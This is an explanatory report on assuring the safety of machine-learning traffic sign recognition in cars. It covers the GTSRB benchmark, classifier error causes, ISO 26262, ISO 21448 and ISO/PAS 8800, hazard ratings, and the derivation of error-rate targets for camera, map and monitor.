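# Assuring the safety of machine learning perception in vehicles, from traffic sign recognition to platooning

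## How a vehicle reads a traffic sign and what can go wrong

Traffic sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from the images of a camera in the vehicle. It is one task of the perception component, the software that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "speed limit 60" or "pedestrian ahead". Most perception components today rely on machine learning. Engineers collect labelled example images rather than writing rules for what a sign looks like, and a training program adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until the network's outputs match the labels. This works very well, but engineers cannot check the resulting software by reading it. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) note in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of ways to test such software, that a network may contain hundreds of millions of these numbers and will occasionally fail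 on new inputs, and that nobody can work out from the numbers when it will fail.

Carmakers and authorities still have to decide whether a vehicle with such a component is safe enough. Assurance means giving them good grounds for that decision. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, write of "justified confidence" in the learned component. Traffic sign recognition is convenient for studying the problem because the task is narrow and the consequence of a wrong answer, that the car adopts the wrong speed, is clear.

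### From the camera to the speed controller

Suppose a car is approaching a German "60" sign at 80 km/h and its camera takes 25 images a second. The car moves just under a metre between images. The sign first appears as a blob about 15 pixels across. A few seconds later it may be 200 pixels across and about to leave the picture.

A neural network first detects possible signs in each image and outputs a box around each one. The software cuts out each box, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to the classifier, which picks one class from a fixed list. The list has 43 classes in this report's running example, and a plain classifier assigns every image to one of them, even if the image shows none of those signs.

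A tracker then links the boxes from successive images, so the software can treat thirty readings as readings of the same sign and wait until they agree. In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) used sequences of German signs to test a rule that accepts a class only after *k* identical readings in a row. Wrong readings were more common in the early frames, when the sign was far away and its image coarse. A larger *k* mostly lowered the error rate, but it also delays the decision. Ten frames take 0.4 seconds at 25 images a second, and a car at 80 km/h covers nine metres in that time.

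Many cars also carry a digital map with a speed limit for each stretch of road. If the camera and the map both give 60, the software has two reasons to adopt that limit. If they disagree, either may be wrong, because the map may predate a new sign or the camera may have picked up a sign for a different road. The designers have to decide in advance which source the software should use in each situation. At roadworks, for example, temporary limits are a reason to prefer the camera.

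The accepted limit finally goes to the speed controller, which lowers the target speed from 80 to 60 and brakes or eases off the accelerator. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, describes a shorter chain, in which a look-up table turns the class directly into a command to brake or accelerate. A wrong class then immediately becomes a wrong command unless other software checks it first, and the paper proposes such a check.

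### Training, accuracy and scores

During training, a program feeds the network an image, compares the output with the correct label and slightly changes the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. The network may fit accidental details of these images, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to how well it will classify new ones. Developers therefore keep some images out of training and measure the test accuracy, which is the share of those images that the network classifies correctly.

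A classifier's measured accuracy depends on how developers choose the images they hold out of training. Vieira (2025), in *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM*, trained an older kind of classifier that works on the edges in an image. It scored 98.9% on a random fifth of the images set aside for validation and 89.7% on the separate test set. Part of that gap probably arose because the random split put near-identical pictures of the same sign in both the training and validation sets.

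Both figures come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which researchers have commonly used to compare systems since its release in 2011. To make it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video while driving on German roads by day in March, October and November 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They cut out images of individual signs, 30 for each physical sign, taken as the car approached. They then dropped short sequences and rare classes, reducing the number of classes from 70 to 43. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), which also uses the data, gives the split as 39,209 training and 12,630 test images.

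Machines outperformed people early on: in the 2011 GTSRB competition, a committee of neural networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 98.84% for the average human participant and 99.22% for the best one. The top score on the organisers' leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, is now 99.71%, or about 37 errors in 12,630 images. Some papers report higher scores. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (Haloi, 2015) reported 99.81%, and Vieira cites a 2023 result of 99.91% by Triki and colleagues, the highest figure found for this report. These scores are not always comparable. *Attention to detail* (Naz, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.87% using its own division of the images, and elsewhere gives the accuracy of its base model as 82.1%. GTSRB is now a historical benchmark because its scores hardly distinguish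 one good classifier from another.

Along with the class, a classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to take a score of 0.98 for a 98% chance of being right. The arithmetic behind the score does not support that. The network computes a raw number *z* for each of the 43 classes, and a formula named softmax turns these into scores that add up to 1:

score of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₄₃))

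If the raw numbers are 9 for "60", 5 for "80" and 0 for every other class, the score for "60" is 0.98. Doubling all the raw numbers raises that score to 0.9997, although the image and the ranking of the classes are unchanged. The formula does not tie the score to how often the network is right. Training tends to inflate the raw numbers, because larger ones reduce the measured error on images that the network already classifies correctly. Boursinos and Koutsoukos point out that the scores are too high even for images of the kind used in training.

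Developers can correct for this by rescaling the raw numbers until, on a set of held-back images, answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The correction works only for images that resemble the held-back ones. Because the scores for the listed classes must add up to 1, a picture of something else can still get a high score for "60". Separate monitoring software is needed to recognise such pictures while the vehicle drives.

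### Kinds of error and their causes

The detector may overlook a sign, in which case the car keeps the old limit. It may also report a phantom sign, such as a picture on an advertisement or a speed sticker on the back of a lorry. The classifier may mistake a real 60 sign for an 80. Sometimes every step works and the car still adopts the wrong limit because the sign governs another lane. For example, a car on the motorway may correctly classify a "60" sign that applies only to the exit ramp beside it.

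GTSRB measures only misclassification. Each image is already cropped around one sign, so a classifier cannot miss a sign or report one that does not exist. *GLARE* (2022), which presents a dataset of signs in sun glare, similarly notes that the accuracies near 99.7% depend on a detector having already found and cropped the sign.

Distance is the most common cause of misclassification. All the methods that Stallkamp and colleagues compared did worst on the smallest images, where the digits on a speed limit sign run together. The algorithms, unlike people, also did worse on very close signs, which the researchers attribute to motion blur and double images. Most confusions were between signs of the same family. The classifier got the round shape right but misread the number, which gives the speed limit.

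Too much light can make a sign unreadable. More than 15% of the 2011 winning committee's errors came from a single physical sign, a yellow diamond that marks a priority road. In about half of the images of that sign, the camera had overexposed it so badly that most of the yellow centre was gone. Reflections and graffiti accounted for a few more errors.

Signs also age, and authorities introduce new ones. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents artificial images of 211 classes of German signs, including faded colours, dirt and the marks of worn stickers, because clean signs make the task too easy. Some of its classes are designs that Germany published in 2020, ten years after the GTSRB recordings. A classifier with 43 classes will misclassify a new design outside those classes, because it must assign every sign to one of the 43.

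In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained in one region often do much worse in another, even on signs that nominally mean the same thing. They merged sign collections from around the world into one dataset with 454 classes, and they also warn that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real roads.

### Supervision, hazards and risk

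With driver assistance, the car may display the speed limit or adjust its speed, but the driver is watching the road, can see the same sign and is expected to overrule a wrong reading. In automated driving, nobody supervises while the function is active, so the vehicle itself has to cope with the error. Some systems fall between the two, and let the driver look away but require them to take over on request. Aslansefat and colleagues want to pass very doubtful readings to the driver, or to a remote operator if the vehicle has no steering wheel, but they concede that there may not always be time. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in the five seconds a person might need to look up and understand the situation.

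In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car travelling at 80 km/h past a school where the limit is 30. A misread sign is one possible cause of this hazard. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Borg and colleagues cite a definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury, which allows some risk but requires someone to decide how much is acceptable. Under ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, engineers also assess how well the driver could control the situation. They use all three factors to grade how strictly they must develop the function.

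Any judgement about a vehicle's safety must state where the vehicle will drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design a driving function. A simple example is German motorways by day, without snow. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test accuracy can be part of that evidence.

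### What 98% accuracy leaves open

The classifier is a weak component on its own. Aslansefat and colleagues trained a network that classified 97.97% of the GTSRB test images correctly, which means it got roughly 250 wrong. It misread 15 of the 450 images of the "60" sign.

Whether those 15 matter depends first on what the network took them for. A car that reads 60 as 20 may obstruct the traffic behind it, while one that reads 60 as 120 is more likely to hit someone crossing the road. The benchmark's organisers chose to count every misclassification the same. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades each possible confusion from 0 to 2 by how dangerous it is. A "60" read as 50, 70 or 80 counts as 1, while a "60" read as 20, 30, 100 or 120 counts as 2. Two classifiers with the same 98% accuracy can score very differently on this scale. The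 grades are a judgement, and reading a "60" as 80 near a school might also deserve a 2.

How the errors are spread over time matters just as much. The test set has 30 images of each of 421 physical signs. If the 250 errors are spread evenly, there is less than one misread frame per sign, and a tracker that waits for several identical readings will remove nearly all of them. If the errors are clustered, about eight signs are misread in every frame, and waiting does not help. The overexposed priority sign suggests that real errors do cluster. Low sun, for example, affects every sign along a westbound road on the same evening, and every car on that road with the same camera and software.

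The consequences of a wrong reading depend on what the vehicle does with it, even when the classifier and its accuracy are identical. If the car only shows a symbol on the dashboard, a "60" misread as "80" is a nuisance. If the map still holds 60 and the designers made the car use the lower limit, the error has no effect on the car's speed. If the car speeds up to 80 with nobody watching, the error may cause an accident.

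### Platoons

A misread sign can also affect vehicles whose own software made no mistake. In a platoon, several vehicles follow one another closely under automatic control. Basic adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set distance using the vehicle's own sensors, usually radar or a camera, so it can respond only after they detect a change in the distance or speed of the vehicle ahead. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data that other vehicles send by radio, such as their current acceleration, so a follower can start braking at almost the same moment as the vehicle in front. This allows shorter gaps, which save road space and, especially for lorries, fuel. At 80 km/h, a one-second gap is 22 metres and a half-second gap is 11. If the leading vehicle mistakes a "60" for a "30" and brakes, every vehicle behind it has to brake too, within whatever gap it has.

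## Which safety standards apply and where they fall short for learned components

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to the sign classifier, and they differ in the causes of harm they cover. Suppose a car reads a "60" sign as "80". If a bit flipped in the computer's memory or a programmer swapped two entries in the list of classes, the cause is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. If every part worked as built but the system could not read digits washed out by low sun, the cause is a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both documents to components that contain a trained model. All three are voluntary in themselves, and vehicle approval law is separate.

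### How ISO 26262 treats software

Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list hazardous events and rate each one by severity, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) and controllability. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D for the greatest risk. Events with low ratings are labeled QM (quality management), meaning the manufacturer's normal quality process is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "a wrong sign reading shall not make the car exceed the speed limit", and break it down into hardware and software requirements.

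The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the target is less than one violation of a safety goal per 100 million hours of operation. The standard has no such target for software. It relies instead on the principle, spelled out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), that the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable if engineers develop the software with enough rigour. The ASIL determines how much rigour is enough.

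Part 6 of the standard turns that rigour into a sequence of steps called the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from safety requirements to an architecture, a specification for each software unit, and finally code. They then work up the right arm, testing the units, then the assembled software, and then the finished software against the safety requirements. Each test on the right arm has a matching specification on the left.

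A unit that compares the speed limit from the camera with the one from the map might be specified to return the lower of the two, except at roadworks, where the camera's reading counts. The code is perhaps twenty lines long, so a colleague can check it against the specification and notice if the programmer forgot the roadworks exception. The testers also measure code coverage, the share of statements and branches that their tests have run. If no test has reached the roadworks branch, they can see the gap in the coverage results and write another test. Afterwards, anyone can trace a line of code back through the specification to the safety goal and the hazard behind it.

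### The same steps for a network of learned weights

The sign classifier lacks a complete specification. Regulations fix the shape, colours and lettering of a "60" sign exactly, but the classifier receives a small grid of pixels, and no regulation defines which of the possible grids show a "60" sign that is tilted, faded or half hidden by a branch. Salay and Czarnecki make the same point about pedestrians. They also reject using the training images as the specification. A specification covers every possible input, whereas the training images are a finite sample in which dangerous cases tend to be rare.

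Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications instead. An invariant, for example, specifies a change to the input that must not affect the output. "Making the image 10% darker must not change the class" covers an unlimited number of images, and engineers can test it without labelling any of them. A necessary condition might be that the classifier may output "60" only if the image shows a round sign with a red rim. Checking this condition requires software that recognises such a sign, which engineers would also teach by example, so the same difficulty returns. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

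In a code review, a reviewer can check that the short program running the network has 43 outputs and scales the images correctly. But the network's weights determine whether it answers "60" or "80", and nobody can check these internal numbers by reading them. Judging by the layers that Aslansefat and colleagues describe, even their small sign classifier has several hundred thousand weights, and nobody can trace a requirement, such as correct readings at dusk, to a particular group of them.

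High code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and is almost no evidence of thorough testing. The network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single picture of a "60" sign runs practically every line of code and gives much the same coverage as all 12,630 test images in GTSRB.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of Part 6 these obstacles rule out. They went through its methods for testing and for verification, which here means checks such as reviews and analyses of the design and code. They counted highly recommended methods double and averaged over the four ASILs. With this weighting, about half of the methods in each group still apply to a component with understandable code but no specification. If the component has a specification but nobody can understand its code, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification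 methods do. A neural network lacks both a complete specification and understandable code, so at most about half of the testing methods and a quarter of the verification methods can apply to it.

### The 40% figure

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) classifies the techniques that Part 6 requires as applicable to a learned component, applicable after some adaptation, or not applicable. About 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units were not applicable, which is roughly 14 of the 75 techniques in Part 6. Papers on learned components often quote the 40% figure. Aslansefat and colleagues report it as about 40% of "software safety methods", which sounds broader than it is.

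The count also gives all techniques equal weight, even though losing code review is a much more serious problem for a neural network than losing a rule about naming variables. The analysis is also out of date because it used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which a second edition replaced in 2018.

That second edition is still current, so a team working on a sign classifier has a Part 6 written for programmers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) passed its last review in 2024 without changes. The *Road vehicles* entry from DIN, the German standards institute, lists a revision that began in October 2024. According to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the third edition is meant to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, and UL did not expect it before 2027. The consultancy Omnex now expects it in the second quarter of 2028, and its *Automotive Standards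 Update* (2026) lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps that the committees still have to address.

### ISO 21448 and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise even when nothing is broken. Its subject is usually abbreviated to SOTIF. These hazards can come from an insufficient specification or from insufficient performance. In Germany, for example, a small plate under some speed limit signs indicates that the limit applies only to lorries. The specification is insufficient if the car's designers never thought of these plates, and the performance is insufficient if they did but the camera cannot resolve the plate in time. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and faults that ISO 26262 covers.

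An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without causing harm. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a triggering condition as one under which an insufficiency can lead to hazardous behaviour. In the case of the overexposed priority sign in GTSRB, the weakness was that the camera could not handle a very bright surface, and the triggering condition was strong light on a yellow sign. Engineers therefore have to look for combinations of a weakness and a circumstance, which a list of the classifier's average errors does not identify.

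The standard classifies the scenarios that a car may meet by whether the engineers know of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. A clean "60" sign at noon is known and safe. The same sign in low sun becomes known and hazardous once testers find that the classifier misreads it. A sign design that authorities introduced after the team collected its images may be unknown and hazardous if nobody on the team has thought of it. Many other situations are unknown and safe, because nobody has considered them but the car would handle them well.

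Development should shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. Engineers can make a known scenario safe by improving the classifier, or they can exclude it from the operational design domain, for example by switching the function off in low sun. They have to find unknown scenarios through driving, simulation and search, and each one they find moves into the known group. Because they can never show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, the manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A further clause of the ISO standard covers monitoring the function after release.

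The manufacturer has to justify how much risk is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several accepted rationales, including that the new function must be at least as safe overall as the system it replaces and that its safety benefit must outweigh the risks it introduces. Engineers use such a criterion to derive validation targets for each class of scenario.

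### Hazards without an ASIL

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, focus mainly on components that can meet ISO 26262 and still contribute to a crash. Their example is a driver assistance function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The perception component misclassifies a similar road nearby as a motorway. The car offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

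The hazard analysis rates this event 2 out of 3 for severity (severe injuries, survival probable), 2 out of 4 for exposure (low probability) and 2 out of 3 for controllability (normally controllable). This combination gives QM, so Part 6 imposes no special requirements on the component. ISO 21448 still requires the engineers to assess the remaining risk, even though the exposure is low, because neither the severity nor the controllability rating is zero.

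The example is constructed, and the paper assumes that the remaining risk is too high. The reasoning still seems right, and it also applies to traffic signs. A sign reader in a car with an attentive driver may well be rated QM because the driver is expected to notice a wrong limit. But its classifier will still misread signs, and a driver who has come to trust it may stop checking. A team that ended its safety analysis at the QM rating would never look for the triggering conditions behind these misreadings.

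### ISO/PAS 8800 clause by clause

ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related AI in series production road vehicles and does not replace the other two. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional software around it stays under ISO 26262, even inside the same AI system. In the sign reader, the program that crops and scales each box and the unit that compares camera and map are both conventional. The hazard analysis also stays at the level of the whole vehicle, so the classifier's developers receive their safety requirements from outside.

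The life cycle in clause 7 is iterative. If the developers cannot meet a requirement, for example because they lack suitable images, they go back to the vehicle's designers, who may narrow the operating conditions or add another sensor.

Clause 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the assurance argument and comes before the technical clauses. The argument is this important because, according to the introduction, AI has too many applications and the technology changes too fast for a document to specify in detail which processes or product characteristics make the risk low enough. Each project must therefore build its own argument. For the sign classifier, the main claim might be that its misreadings cause no unreasonable risk on German motorways by day. If the team writes this claim down early, it knows which evidence it will need. Clause 8 also covers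 the categories of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning.

Under Clause 9, which covers requirements, developers define the range of inputs in more detail and set limits on wrong outputs. For signs, the input range could cover the size in pixels, the angle of the sun and the amount of dirt. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of their motorway detector, which must get at least 99% of its classifications right and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second and, if the score drops below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

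The first two of these numbers are a poor match. If the detector classifies as often as it computes its score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other requirement allows one. The paper presents its numbers only as a proof of concept, and it adds a step that could expose such a mismatch, in which the team estimates the resulting risk from tests, compares it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightens the requirements if the risk is too high. Still, a team can follow the procedure and write a requirement that has no effect because another is stricter.

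Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology and the architecture around it. One common measure is a safety cage, a simple conventional monitor that blocks dangerous outputs of the model. Skoglund and colleagues apply it to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery, where the monitor uses voltage and temperature to prevent overheating. They caution that the model is free of safety requirements only if the monitor catches all of its dangerous failures. A cage for the sign reader could reject any limit more than 20 km/h above the one in the map, but it would still accept an "80" where the true limit and the map are both 60. Some safety requirements would therefore still apply to the classifier.

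ISO/PAS 8800 departs furthest from ordinary software practice in Clause 11, which covers data. The clause gives the dataset its own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance, and includes a safety analysis of how shortcomings in the data could lead to harm. Abbaspour and colleagues stress the two-way link between each safety requirement and the data requirements. If the classifier must read signs in low sun, a data requirement states how many such images the team needs, and anyone who later finds those images can see why they were included. This restores some of the traceability lost in the network's weights, but only between the hazard and the images. It doesn't guarantee that the network learned what the engineers intended from them.

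Clause 12 separates verification from validation. In verification, the team checks whether the classifier meets its requirements, for example a maximum error rate on small images. In validation, the team checks whether meeting those requirements makes the vehicle safe, which also depends on the tracker, the map and the speed controller. The clause covers virtual and physical tests of both the component and the integrated system. Skoglund and colleagues suggest supplementing traditional methods with AI-specific ones, such as adding noise to the input, computing error rates with confidence intervals, and using the model's mathematics to search for inputs on which it fails.

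The remaining clauses cover how to analyse errors and their causes (13), operation (14) and the software tools used in development (15). For instance, a carmaker that retrains its classifier on new signs has to validate and approve the retrained version before sending it to the cars.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO states in the scope that the document concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. This is the largest omission, because nearly every current sign classifier is a deep neural network. Two annexes address the problem more directly, one by analyzing the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and the other by explaining how to identify software units within a neural network. Both are informative, which in ISO's vocabulary means that they contain no requirements.

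The document also lets each project set its own acceptable rate of misread signs. Two manufacturers could follow every clause, choose error rates that differ by a factor of ten, and both have a well-formed argument. The assessor must then judge the arguments on their merits, which takes more expertise than checking a list of required techniques.

ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, and the work is still at an early stage. ISO has abandoned a plan to split the document into two publicly available specifications. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are meant to cover requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. Work began in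 June 2026 on two related technical reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could help anyone choosing an error measure for a classifier. ISO 21448 is also under revision, and DIN dates the start of that work to October 2025.

### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

Two further documents apply when the car drives itself. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on the safety of automated driving from design until after release. It covers levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, according to BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems — Design, verification and validation*. At level 3 a person must take over on request, while at level 4 nobody needs to take over within the vehicle's operational design domain. An annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

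UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not cover a sign reader that only assists a driver. It is built around the safety case. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) includes a vehicle that is "part of a team such as a platoon", so the standard is relevant to the lorries discussed later. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition added autonomous trucking. According to the text on the catalogue site GlobalSpec, the standard also covers incomplete or biased training data.

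### Can the old approach be adapted?

Researchers disagree on whether ISO 26262 can be extended to learned models. Salay and Czarnecki think that much of it can, and rewrote Part 6 requirement by requirement to show how. Their version first limits machine learning to safety requirements that ordinary programming cannot meet. It then replaces the complete specification with the strongest partial one that engineers can write, plus requirements on the data. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, 2018) identified three adaptations as critically needed, and *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) proposes adding machine learning phases to the standard's life cycle. This view is plausible because much of the standard does not depend on how a unit works internally. Hazard analysis, architecture and integration tests make as much sense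 for a sign reader with a neural network as for one without.

Aslansefat and colleagues take the opposite view, that the conventional methods are insufficient or inapplicable for machine learning. The best reason to agree with them is that the principle behind those methods, that rigour makes software safe enough, is less plausible for learned components than for handwritten code. Reviews and coverage measurements find the mistakes that programmers make, but a team can train a network with great care, document every step, and still end up with one that misreads signs at dusk. ISO comes close to conceding this when it explains why ISO/PAS 8800 lacks detailed requirements.

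ISO 26262 adapts well to everything around the neural network. The network itself still needs careful development, but that no longer justifies concluding that failures will be rare, so someone has to measure how often they occur. This requires a target expressed as a probability, which Part 6 of the standard does not have.

The table shows the main gaps in ISO 26262 for a learned component and how far the later documents close them. ISO/TS 5083 has no column because it builds on ISO/PAS 8800 for the trained model.

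| Gap in ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Partly closed: treats a poor specification as a cause of hazards and has engineers search for missing scenarios | Partly closed: adds a defined range of inputs and requirements on the data | Partly closed: the safety case must deal with incomplete or biased training data |
| No traceable code | Open: traces hazards to triggering conditions, not into the model | Partly closed: links safety requirements to datasets, but not to weights | Partly closed: links claims to evidence, but not to weights |
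| No meaningful code coverage | Partly closed: looks at coverage of scenarios instead | Partly closed: guidance on testing the model, without details for deep networks | Left to the safety case |
| No numerical target for software | Partly closed: acceptance criteria for the whole function, with figures chosen by the manufacturer | Partly closed: guidance on metrics and thresholds, with figures chosen by the project | Left to the safety case |

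## Setting requirements for the model and its data

Engineers derive the requirements for a sign classifier from the harm the whole vehicle could do if the classifier were wrong. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a school, where the limit drops to 30. The classifier misclassifies the "30" sign as "80", no other software overrides the error, and the car speeds up to 80. A child then runs into the road 15 metres ahead. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 km/h needs about 13 metres to stop. At 80 km/h, the car covers 22 metres in that second, so it hits the child before it begins to brake.

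### Rating a misread "30" sign

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers rate this event on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is S3 because a pedestrian hit at 80 km/h will probably die. Exposure (E0 to E4) is E4 because most cars pass through 30 km/h zones on many of their trips. The classifier's error rate does not affect this rating. Controllability (C0 to C3) is probably C2 because an attentive driver would usually notice the car speeding up past a school and brake.

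Adding the three numbers gives the ASIL, as Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives QM. The numbers for the misread "30" sign add up to 9, so it gets ASIL C.

If nobody supervises the car, nobody will brake, so controllability becomes C3. The sum rises to 10 and the rating to ASIL D, although the camera and classifier are the same. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 in general from automation level 3 upwards. If the car only displays the limit, the driver keeps full control of the speed, so the same misreading gets C0 and therefore QM.

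The opposite error is less dangerous, but a car that reads "80" as "30" on a country road may brake hard for no visible reason, and the car behind may run into it. The table gives illustrative ratings for both errors.

| Misreading | What the car does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 as 80 | Speeds up, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
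| 30 as 80 | Speeds up, no supervision | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| 80 as 30 | Brakes hard, another car close behind | S2 | E3 | C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| 80 as 30 | Only eases off the accelerator | S2 | E3 | C1 | 6 | QM |

Another team might choose different numbers. Manufacturers rarely publish their ratings, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives them for a driverless lorry that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h. The severity and controllability ratings rested entirely on the judgement of experts, who needed several rounds to agree.

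Stolte and colleagues also moved a high rating to a simpler component. They had given ASIL D to the goal that the lorry must not cross the line into traffic, which put the strictest demands on its perception. They then limited the steering angle so that the lorry could only drift slowly into the next lane, giving other drivers time to react. The ASIL D rating moved to the limiter, and the original goal dropped to ASIL B. For a sign reader, a conventional program could prevent the target speed from being raised based on a camera reading alone. The car would then be slow to speed up when it leaves a town.

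The two errors need separate requirements because their ratings differ so much. The eight speed limits in GTSRB allow 56 confusions, half of which make the car go faster. A classifier could meet a requirement of 98% accuracy even if all its errors were "30" signs read as "80". The team therefore has to set a maximum rate for each confusion, or at least for each group of equally dangerous ones.

### From a rating to a number

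An ASIL does not include a number for the acceptable rate of misreadings. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW got such numbers for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The method starts from how often human drivers cause injuries per hour in the same conditions. The system has to do better than that by a chosen factor. The resulting rate is a budget, and each hazardous scenario gets a share of it. For a short-lived scenario, the calculation is:

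injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In one example with illustrative numbers, another vehicle sticks into the lane once every 50 hours. If the car fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. To stay within a budget of one death per billion hours, the car can fail to react in only one of every two million encounters. ISO 26262 rates the same event only ASIL B because the situation is fairly rare, so a team relying on that rating would not realize how demanding the requirement is.

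The same calculation works for the "30" sign. Assume the car passes one such sign per hour, that wrongly adopting 80 leads to a collision with a pedestrian once in 10,000 cases, and that half of these collisions are fatal. With the same budget, the car may adopt 80 at no more than one "30" sign in 50,000. The collision figure is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the requirement. The team should therefore record where each number came from and replace the guesses as data arrives.

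Such a target must also specify the conditions under which it applies. A system that averages one misreading in 50,000 over a year could have a far higher error rate in low sun. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work on performance targets and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. It also notes that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" without defining it.

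The target is defined per sign, but the classifier processes single frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula that uses the probabilities of errors in single frames to bound the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors. The formula may have to change with the conditions, because a sticker on the sign, for example, can make the classifier misread every frame.

### Dividing the target among camera, map and monitor

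To demonstrate one error in 50,000 directly, the team would have to drive past well over 100,000 "30" signs. Engineers prefer to divide the target among several components. Suppose the car adopts the false 80 only if three things happen together:

- the camera software misreads the sign, which happens at 1% of "30" signs;
- the map also holds 80, which is true for 2% of them;
- the run-time monitor, which judges whether the reading can be trusted, misses the error, as it does for 10% of misreadings.

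Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Each component has a modest requirement that the team can check with a few thousand signs.

Werling and colleagues show how much this can reduce testing. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Adding one failure to each count, to be cautious, gives failure rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. At these rates, two sensors fail together about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 faultless stops to reach the same estimate.

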